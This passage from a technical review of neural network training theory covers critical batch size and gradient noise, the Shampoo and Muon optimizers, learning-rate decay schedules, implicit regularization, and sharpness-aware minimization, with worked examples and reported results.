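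| 4 million | 125,000 | 500 billion |
| 16 million | 106,250 | 1.7 trillion |

Increasing the batch size from 250,000 to 1 million tokens cuts the number of updates by 60 percent and requires 60 percent more data. Increasing it from 4 million to 16 million tokens cuts the number of updates by only 15 percent and more than triples the data required.

### Predictions and measurements

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation. Equal curvature in every direction is unrealistic, and the theory considers only the next update. They tested it by training models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. These are some of their averages over training:

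| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying house numbers (images) | 4,000 | 500 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs (images) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Reconstructing house numbers (images) | 2 | 40 |
| Predicting text (tokens) | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one (frames) | 300,000 | 3 million |

As an estimate of the largest useful batch size, the noise scale was too high for some tasks and too low for others, by up to a factor of 20. That makes it a poor guide for choosing between 1 million and 2 million tokens, but the estimate is impressive across tasks whose largest useful batches range from tens of examples to millions. The trade-off curve also fitted most training runs well. The noise scale and the largest useful batch size both typically rose during training, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays roughly constant.

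The formula leaves out the optimizer, but *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam than with ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

### GPT-3's batch sizes

OpenAI measured the noise scale while training GPT-3 and used it "to guide our choice of batch size", according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which cites the 2018 paper. Batch size grew with model size. The three smallest of the eight models, with up to 760 million parameters, used batches of 0.5 million tokens, and the largest used 3.2 million.

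This decision is documented, and the explanation came before it. Knowing only that large batches eventually stop helping would not have given the team a specific batch size. The team also already knew the idea, since McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei were all among GPT-3's authors. But it is unclear from the word "guide" how much the theory influenced the choice. The team did not publish the noise measurements behind its batch sizes or compare those sizes with others, so whether the theory improved GPT-3 is unknown.

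### More data, larger batches

Later measurements suggest that model size was the wrong thing to adjust for. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying model size and the amount of data separately. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, allowing 20 percent more data than the most efficient batch needs, whereas the 2018 definition allowed 100 percent more. On the trade-off curve, the stricter definition gives a fifth of the 2018 value, or 200,000 tokens in the example above.

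With the amount of data fixed, the critical batch size grew only as the 0.087 power of model size, so doubling the model raised it by about 6 percent. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, the fitted law for D training tokens was

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

so doubling the data raised it by almost 40 percent.

All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. For that amount of data, this formula gives a batch size of about 5.7 million tokens, regardless of model size. The formula was fitted only to runs of about 2 billion to 25 billion tokens, but if it holds at 300 billion, the smallest models could have used batches eleven times larger and finished sooner.

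Zhang and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for each finding. Once a network is wide enough, widening it further hardly changes how it trains at any batch size, so the critical batch size can't change much either. To explain the effect of data, they analyzed linear regression, where longer training reduces the systematic error and leaves mostly noise, which a larger batch averages out. When noise dominates, the predicted exponent lies between 0 and 0.5, depending on the data. The measured exponent of 0.47 falls inside that range, but most plausible results would too.

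In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) confirmed in hundreds of models at Cerebras, a chip company, that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues had forecast the critical batch size from the loss in 2020, but Bergsma and colleagues found that such a law works only at a fixed model size or a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Their result is another reason to train small models on a lot of data, since those models have faster updates and a higher limit on batch size.

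They also found that a 610-million-parameter model had a lower loss with batches of 252 sequences (2.563) than with batches of 63 (2.595). The noise-scale theory does not account for this, because its trade-off curve implies that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data.

Bergsma and colleagues also question the learning-rate rules. With learning rate η, weight-decay coefficient λ and a batch of B tokens, an update's influence fades after about 1/(ηλ) later updates, or B/(ηλ) tokens. A developer who doubles the batch size can keep this number of tokens the same by doubling λ and leaving the learning rate unchanged. Tuning weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes they tried, although most of the differences were tiny.

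### Measuring the limit directly

Merrill and colleagues measured losses instead of relying on the noise theory. They took a checkpoint of a partly trained model, continued training it with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this limit started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

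They then trained the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice during training as the measured limit rose, and compared this run with two at fixed batch sizes. The last column gives the loss on correct answers to test questions, in bits per byte.

| Run | Batch size (million tokens) | Updates saved | Final training loss | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing batch | 4.2 to 16.8 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
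| Small batch | 4.2 | none | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| Large batch | 16.8 | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Growing the batch saved many updates with little or no harm to the results. But the training losses differ by less than 0.01, the threshold below which Merrill and colleagues had counted losses as equal when they measured the limit. By that standard, the large batch matched the others on training loss with far fewer updates, though it did somewhat worse on the test answers.

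The noise scale may be more accurate than this comparison suggests. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, measured it in 433 training runs. It was too low for language models and image generators and too high for image classifiers, much as in 2018, but the errors did not reach several orders of magnitude. They suggest that Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the largest batch size that still trains successfully, which is larger than the batch size where efficiency starts to drop. Uneven curvature could explain the remaining error for language models, because some tokens are far more common than others.

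Aach and colleagues also found that models of different sizes had similar noise scales and critical batch sizes at the same loss. This finding is hard to reconcile with a limit that depends only on data, because a larger model needs less data to reach a given loss. The discrepancy may be too small to notice in models of up to a billion parameters.

### What developers do now

Recent public reports on language models mostly describe choosing the batch size by fitting laws or comparing losses directly. For its 2024 language model, DeepSeek fitted a law relating the best batch size to total computation, in which ten times the computation called for a batch about twice as large. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports batch sizes calculated from Zhang and colleagues' formula, with a 20 percent safety margin, and rounded down to a power of two. This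 gives a batch of about 2.1 million tokens for the longest runs, which used 152 billion tokens. The K2-Horizon team used a square-root law to design its small-scale test but chose its batch size from the losses. Some teams don't optimize the batch size. Zhou and colleagues, for example, fixed it at 4 million tokens while they fitted a law for the learning rate.

A few researchers still measure gradient noise, mainly to decide when to increase the batch size. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), Gray, Tiwari and colleagues raised the batch size roughly in step with the noise scale while training a 111-million-parameter language model, and reached the same loss with fewer tokens than at a fixed batch size. Aach and colleagues mention an image generator whose developers used the noise scale to schedule batches up to ten times larger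 in the last tenth of training. OpenAI and other closed developers may well do the same without publishing it.

Ai2 now uses theory as a starting point and corrects it by experiment. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 23 billion parameters whose batch grew from about 1 million to 24 million tokens. The team scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, but the loss curve bent visibly at the later increases, as if the rate had become slightly too low. After repeated tuning runs, they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 0.53, which raises the learning rate by an extra 2 percent for each doubling of the batch.

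McCandlish and colleagues had suggested that the exponent might exceed one half because Adam's running average of gradient sizes takes time to adjust to a less noisy batch. But in Ai2's run that average covered only about 20 updates, and the bends lasted for thousands, so the team concluded that this lag alone could not explain the bends.

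## New optimizers and schedules derived from explanations of old ones

Adam scales the update to each weight separately, without using the matrix structure of a layer's weights. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, uses this structure but requires more computation. An attempt to explain Shampoo led to Muon, which requires less computation than Shampoo and which developers have since used to train several large open language models. Theorists have also explained why lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps so much, but most developers were already doing it by then.

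### What Shampoo does

For a layer with weights W and gradient G, both matrices, Shampoo keeps two running sums, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG. Its update is

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

The optimizer Shampoo shrinks the gradient in directions where it has been large. It was derived from convex optimization, and later researchers described it as an approximation to methods that use the curvature of the loss. A variant won one track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition between training algorithms.

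Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, gave a simpler account. They switched off the running sums, so that L and R depend only on the current gradient. Every matrix equals a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions at right angles to each other and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches those directions. Without the running sums, L and R each divide the singular values by their square roots. Together they cancel Σ, leaving

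W ← W − η UVᵀ

The update keeps the gradient's directions but gives them all the same strength.

This is also a form of steepest descent. An optimizer can choose its step ΔW by minimizing the predicted change in the loss plus a penalty on the size of the step:

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2) ‖ΔW‖²

The best direction depends on how the designer measures size:

| Measure of size | Best direction | Related optimizer |
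|---|---|---|
| Root of the sum of squared entries | −G | Gradient descent |
| Largest single entry | −sign(G) | Adam without running averages |
| Largest stretch (spectral norm) | −UVᵀ | Shampoo without running sums |

The spectral norm makes sense for a layer because it limits how much a change in the weights can alter the layer's output. Bernstein and Newhouse proved that, for a linear model with squared error, minimizing a simple upper bound on the loss gives exactly the spectral step, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks. They also listed efficient ways to compute UVᵀ, including Newton–Schulz iteration.

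### Muon step by step

Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon in October 2024. At each update, it does the following for every hidden weight matrix:

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, M ← μM + G, with μ around 0.95. This is momentum, and it averages out some of the noise.
2. Divide M by the root of the sum of its squared entries to get X, then apply X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
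3. Subtract ηX from the weights.

The second step changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves U and V unchanged. Repeating it brings the singular values close to 1 without calculating U, V or Σ.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and M has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 9, for the direction in which both inputs rise together, and 1, for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The five repetitions give:

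| Repetition | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The result has rows (0.73, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.73). Exact orthogonalization would give (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.02, Muon lowers the two diagonal weights by about 0.015 and barely changes the others. Adam without its running averages would use only the signs of the gradient entries, which are all positive, so its update would be a matrix of ones. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the update makes no change in the weak direction.

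Muon's extra calculations typically add less than 1 percent to the computation needed to train a language model. Developers still use AdamW for embeddings, the output layer and weights that don't form matrices.

### Theory first, then a speed contest

Bernstein and Newhouse's paper came out in September 2024, and Bernstein had been posting about spectral steepest descent for some months before. They sent the paper to Jordan, who took the Newton–Schulz method from it. The theory therefore came before Muon and contributed to its design. Shampoo's good results alone would have justified using Shampoo, but not dropping its running sums.

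The idea of orthogonalizing gradients was older, though. Carlson and colleagues used it in 2015 for simpler kinds of network, and another group tried it in 2022 but got worse results than with well-tuned gradient descent with momentum. Much of what made Muon practical came from experiments, including applying momentum before orthogonalization and choosing coefficients that bring the singular values to roughly 1 in few repetitions. Theory suggested treating embeddings differently from hidden layers, but the decision to train the output layer with AdamW was purely empirical.

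In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record by 35 percent in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. This is better evidence for Muon than an ordinary comparison, because anyone who could tune AdamW to do as well could have taken the record back.

### Adoption in large models

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, tested Muon on a larger scale in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Muon's advantage shrank with larger models and more data because some weights kept growing. Adding weight decay fixed this. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both AdamW and plain Muon.

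The Moonshot team also changed the size of the updates. For a full-rank matrix with dimensions A and B, the typical entry of an orthogonalized update is 1/√max(A, B), or about 0.016 for a square matrix of width 4,096. The team multiplied the update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical entry to 0.2, about the same as with AdamW. Practitioners could then use Muon with learning rates and weight decay tuned for AdamW.

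Moonshot's report cites the spectral-norm argument and calls Muon's constraint on the weights more reasonable than Adam's, but Moonshot derived its scaling rule by matching AdamW, not from that argument. Bernstein's derivation multiplies the update by the square root of the ratio of the weight matrix's two dimensions. For square matrices, this factor is 1 at every width, while Moonshot's grows with width. PyTorch, a widely used software library, now includes Muon with both scaling rules and Jordan's original one.

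Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In 2025 it used a variant of Muon to train the much larger Kimi K2. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and the later GLM-5 among the open models trained with Muon, and the blogger varunneal also lists GLM 4.5.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters using Muon, AdamW and SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo that runs Adam in rotated coordinates. Muon and SOAP consistently reached lower losses than AdamW and handled very large batches better, up to 100 million tokens.

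The test scores were less consistent. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens averaged 63.5 percent on coding tests, compared with 59.0 for AdamW with batches of 25 million. But it scored 80.8 percent on mathematics, compared with AdamW's 84.0. Only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually at the start, so the optimizer may not explain the whole difference.

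### Smaller gains against a well-tuned baseline

Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's computation to reach the same performance, making it almost twice as efficient. Other measurements show much smaller gains. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18 times.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many optimizer comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe based on GPT-3 made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as the one claimed for many new optimizers. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. To measure speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's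 losses and calculated how much data AdamW would need to match each alternative.

No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all used the matrix structure of the weights, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. At that size, with eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, Muon averaged 66.98 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 67.15 percent for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with compute-optimal data.

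That prediction extrapolates a long way, and NVIDIA's results with larger models don't support it. Batch size probably explains some of the conflict, because Muon's advantage tends to grow with it. Wen and colleagues found that the best batches for their small models were a fraction of a million tokens or somewhat more, while NVIDIA started at 25 million. But NVIDIA tuned each optimizer less thoroughly than Wen and colleagues did. It matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's and reused the learning rate, so its comparison could favor either optimizer.

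Tuning matters just as much when comparing versions of Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reexamined a new weight-decay rule for Muon that seemed to save a third of the computation. About 90 percent of the improvement in loss disappeared once both versions had their best settings. The remainder grew with model size, but the largest model tested had only 15 million active parameters.

### Random singular values work too

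Muon's success does not prove that the spectral-norm theory is right. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory with Kaon, an optimizer that replaces the gradient's singular values with random numbers. Kaon performed about as well as Muon on GPT-2-style models.

They also tried a family of updates that raise each singular value s to the power 1 − 2c. Setting c = 0 gives gradient descent, and c = 1/2 gives exact orthogonalization. The best values of c were between 1/2 and 1, where the weakest directions get the largest updates. In the two-by-two example, c = 2/3 would move the weak direction about twice as far as the strong one. No norm of the kind used in the theory produces such an update.

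Removing the largest 5 percent of singular values improved on gradient descent but didn't match Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that an optimizer has to suppress the large singular values and use a well-chosen step size, and that the exact shape of the update hardly matters. Their experiments were small, but Moonshot also found that doubling the number of Newton–Schulz repetitions made orthogonalization more accurate without improving the model. Khona and colleagues, however, found a slightly lower loss with exact orthogonalization.

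The spectral-norm theory may therefore be like μP's original derivation, which led to a useful method but only partly explained why it works.

### Why the learning rate has to fall

Muon also differs from strict steepest descent in the length of its steps. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) notes that spectral steepest descent multiplies UVᵀ by the sum of the gradient's singular values, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. Muon leaves out this factor. For a single weight with loss w² and a learning rate of 0.1, Muon without momentum moves the weight by 0.1 at every step, so the weight ends up jumping back and forth across zero. *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) shows that even on a simple bowl-shaped loss, Muon's steps must shrink to zero for it to reach the minimum.

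Ordinary gradient descent has a similar problem because its gradients are noisy. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) gives the classical result that it converges on average if the learning rate diminishes over time, but this doesn't tell developers how fast to lower the rate. Many used a cosine curve, which falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

In 2023, Aaron Defazio and colleagues worked out the best schedule for convex losses. Suppose that training starts at a distance r from the minimum, that gradients have a length of at most g, and that there are T updates. With a constant learning rate η, classical theory guarantees that the average of all the weights visited has an excess loss of at most

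r²/(2ηT) + ηg²/2

The first term is the distance still to cover, and the second comes from overshooting. The best learning rate is r/(g√T), which gives a bound of rg/√T. But developers normally keep the final weights, not the average, and the bound for the final weights multiplies the overshooting term by roughly the logarithm of T. For 100,000 updates and the best constant rate, this bound is about 3.6 times larger.

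A linear decay removes this penalty. In a run with a constant learning rate η, the change made by update t is present in every later set of weights, so a fraction (T − t)/T of it appears in the average of the weights. A run whose learning rate falls linearly, as η(T − t)/T, applies that same fraction of each change. If the gradients were the same in both runs, its final weights would equal the constant run's average. The gradients differ, but Defazio and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds. In their tests on ten deep learning problems and several language models, linear decay matched or outperformed the usual schedules, including cosine.

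Fabian Schaipp and colleagues applied this kind of analysis in 2025 to a learning rate that stays constant and then falls linearly. Their bound on the loss drops sharply once the decay begins, and so does the loss of real language models, even though that loss isn't convex. This is probably because the weights improve throughout training but bounce around until smaller steps let them settle.

The theory also implies that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, so a run four times as long should use half the rate. Schaipp and colleagues used their bound to choose new rates when extending a run or changing its schedule, and got lower losses on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. In the theory, doubling the data lowers the best rate by 29 percent, compared with 22 percent in Zhou and colleagues' fitted law.

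### Constant first, then decay

Developers had begun using schedules like this before Schaipp and colleagues explained them, because of the observed drop in loss and for practical reasons. The MiniCPM team popularized one in 2024 under the name warmup-stable-decay. A cosine schedule requires developers to choose the length of the run in advance, but a constant rate can continue for as long as there is money and data. Developers can also start a decay from any checkpoint to get a finished model.

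Linear decay was also common before Defazio and colleagues proved it optimal for the worst case. Developers don't always follow the proof. Khona and colleagues used a warmup-stable-decay schedule whose final phase falls faster than linear decay at first, reaching about 30 percent of the peak learning rate at its halfway point instead of 50 percent.

An optimizer that bounces around more can look worse until the learning rate falls near the end of training. Wen and colleagues found that rankings sometimes reversed during this decay, so they recommend comparing optimizers only once training is finished.

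## Implicit regularization and why trained networks generalize

A better optimizer reduces the training loss faster, but a network is useful only if it also does well on examples outside its training data. In the mid-2010s, many theorists hoped to explain why networks generalize by proving that they are simpler than their number of weights suggests. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) undermined this hope with a simple experiment.

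They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. No rule connects a photograph to a random label, so a network can only memorize the answers. Standard image classifiers did so with unchanged training settings and not much extra time. These are the results for a network with 1.6 million weights:

| Labels | Weight decay and random cropping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
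|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95 percent of the random labels. It still learned 91 percent when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorization.

### Why the old bounds failed

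Theorists had been trying to prove generalization bounds, which have the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The classical complexity terms depend on the model class, the set of functions a network can represent with some choice of weights. One of these terms, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random labels. If the class can fit them perfectly, the term takes its largest value and the bound guarantees nothing.

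Any bound that depends only on the network and the training method has the same problem. It must also hold for random labels, where the test error in the table is 90 percentage points above the training error, so its complexity term must be at least 0.9. For the true labels, such a bound allows a test error of 90 percent, while the measured error was 14 percent. Uniform stability, which limits how much a single training example can affect the trained model, also ignores the labels, so it fails in the same way.

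Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights. They concluded that explicit regularizers such as weight decay often help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

One proposed fix for the bounds was to consider only the functions that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples where even this fails. Uniform convergence is the standard technique of bounding the gap between training and test error for every function in a set at once. In their examples, every classifier in the set had a test error below some small ε, but the tightest possible bound of this kind was above 1 − ε, so if the true error were under 1 percent,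 the bound would be over 99 percent. In the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan adds that the technique may still work when developers use explicit regularization such as weight decay, as most do.

### Which solution training finds

If many settings of a network's weights fit the training data perfectly, generalization depends on which one training finds. Implicit regularization is the tendency of the training procedure to find some of these solutions rather than others, without an added penalty.

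Linear regression with more weights than examples is the simplest case. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The only perfect fit of this form is the one with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). But a small norm doesn't guarantee good results. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed a set of handwritten digits, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

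Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the case of classification. They studied linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. The usual losses then never quite reach zero, so the weights keep growing, and only their direction affects the classifications. The team proved that after t updates the weights are

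w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

Take two examples from their illustration, x₁ = (0.5, 1.5) and x₂ = (1.5, 0.5), and suppose the classifier should give both a positive score w·x. Weights of (1, 0) get both right, but x₁ is then only 0.5 from the boundary. Weights along the diagonal (1, 1) give the largest possible margin, 1.41. Now suppose the dataset contains one copy of x₁ and ten copies of x₂. With an exponential loss, each update adds

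η (e^(−w·x₁) x₁ + 10 e^(−w·x₂) x₂)

Starting from zero, the first update points along x₁ + 10x₂ = (15.5, 6.5), which is 22 degrees from the diagonal. The copies of x₂ soon get higher scores, so their exponentials shrink until all ten together pull no harder than x₁ does alone. After that, the weights grow along the diagonal. With a learning rate of 0.01, the calculation gives:

| Updates | Training loss | Angle from the best direction | Margin |
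|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 22° | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 17° | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 12° | 1.23 |
| 10 million | 0.000005 | 9° | 1.29 |

The extra copies of x₂ leave a lasting difference of about log 10, or 2.3, between the two weights. This difference matters less as the weights grow, but they grow only logarithmically. In general, the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the best direction shrinks only as 1/log t.

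A larger margin also gives a tighter bound on test error. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) shows that if the data can be separated with margin γ, the test error after T updates on m examples is at most about 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), ignoring constants and logarithms. Since γ depends on the labels, the bound can be smaller for learnable data than for randomly labeled data.

The theorem is much narrower than the question of why trained networks generalize. It covers linear classifiers and, under extra conditions, a network in which only one layer is trained. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists later work on deeper networks. The bias toward the largest margin also depends on the optimizer. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, separated the data perfectly but did not approach the largest margin.

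### Did anyone train differently?

Practitioners started using large networks before this theory helped explain why this worked. A large network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, four years before the random-label experiment.

Soudry and colleagues recommended using the error rate on held-out data, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones, so the held-out loss can rise even as the error rate falls. In their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent.

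The advice is sound for classifiers, but anyone who plots both curves can see the same thing without the theorem. It doesn't apply to pretraining a language model, because the loss can't approach zero and developers want to reduce the loss itself.

### Flat and sharp minima

A different account of implicit regularization, based on the shape of the loss around the final weights, did lead to a new training method. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. A flat minimum might generalize better because the loss on new data is shifted slightly from the training loss, and a slight shift raises the loss only a little where it is flat. Flat minima are also simpler in the sense that they require less precise weights.

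In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues used this idea to explain why large batches often gave worse test results. They trained six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Calculating the largest curvature required too much computation, so they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and expressed the increase as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

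| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to much sharper minima in every case. The team suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. But a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Sharpness increased about 170-fold on the digits, where accuracy hardly changed, and only 33-fold on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by five points.

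If this explanation were right, it would be a reason to keep batches small even when chips are plentiful. Hoffer and colleagues disputed it in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). According to the 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, Hoffer's team found that large batches did worse because training with them involved fewer updates, and that enough extra updates removed the gap. Facebook's large-batch ImageNet run also lost no accuracy. But other teams still found a gap after careful tuning.

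Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Consider a tiny network that computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x) and should output 1 when x is 1. Near a solution with positive weights, its squared error is

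(w₁w₂ − 1)²

and the largest curvature at any solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²). With both weights equal to 1, the curvature is 4. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is about 200, though the network computes exactly the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick can make a minimum of a much larger network as sharp as one likes. Sharpness by itself therefore can't determine how well a network generalizes. It could still be a useful signal among the networks that ordinary training produces.

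### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the idea into a training method, usually called SAM. They proved a bound that depends on the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, and used it to motivate a new objective:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε) + λ‖w‖², where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

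The last term is ordinary weight decay, which replaced a more complicated term in the bound. Finding the true maximum at every update would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it:

1. Calculate the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, the approximate worst point nearby.
3. Calculate the gradient there.
4. Return to w and update it with this second gradient.

SAM needs two gradients per update, so each update takes about twice as much computation. A value of 0.05 for ρ worked well in most cases. The table gives some of the error rates:

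| Task | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet, EfficientNet-L2 | 11.8% | 11.4% |

To allow for SAM's extra computation on CIFAR, the team also ran standard training for twice as many passes and reported the better of its results at the two lengths. On ImageNet, with computation held equal, the smaller ResNet-50 had an error of 22.5 percent after 100 passes with SAM, slightly worse than the 22.3 percent after 200 ordinary passes. ResNet-152 had an error of 18.5 percent after 200 passes with SAM, compared with 20.9 percent after 400 ordinary passes, because ordinary training had begun to overfit. SAM therefore helps most when a network has the capacity and the time to memorize.

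SAM was especially robust to wrong labels. When the team corrupted 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels, standard training reached 68.8 percent accuracy on clean test images, while SAM reached 93.4 percent.

The idea that flat minima generalize better led to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that improved results and that people would have been unlikely to find by trial and error. The explanation is less well supported than the method. SAM found flatter minima; in one test, the largest curvature was about 1 with SAM and 24 without it. But SAM worked better when each chip took its own uphill step on a small part of the batch, even though the theorem behind it concerns the loss on the whole training set. Using a more exact gradient of SAM's objective also made the results worse.

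Others have tried to repair the theory with measures of sharpness that don't change when the layers are rescaled. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several of these measures on image and language models. In multiple cases, the sharper models did better on data that differed from the training data.

### SAM and language models

"Sharpness-aware minimization improves language model generalization", a 2021 paper by Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, applied SAM to language models. Researchers continue to revise the method. *SAMPa* (2024) is designed to run SAM's two gradient calculations in parallel, and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes another implementation. These variants show research interest, but they do not establish that a developer has trained a large commercial language model with SAM.

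SAM is less well suited to pretraining language models than to image classification. It doubles the computation needed for each update, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can do only half as much training. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the computation for a model like Chinchilla raises its loss by about 0.02, so SAM would have to lower the loss by more than that to be worth using. A model that sees most of its text only once also has little opportunity to memorize it. Fine-tuning on a small dataset seems a more promising use, because it requires little extra computation and the risk of overfitting is higher.

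### Training without gradient noise

Keskar's account credited the noise in small batches with finding good minima. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested whether that noise was essential. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images for every update, which removes the noise from sampling batches. They then added changes one at a time:

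| Training | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, batches of 128 images | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, new learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Also limit the size of each gradient (clipping) | 93.85% |
| Also add a gradient penalty | 94.70% |
| Also double the learning rate | 95.54% |
| Also calculate the penalty on blocks of 32 images, not 128 | 95.68% |

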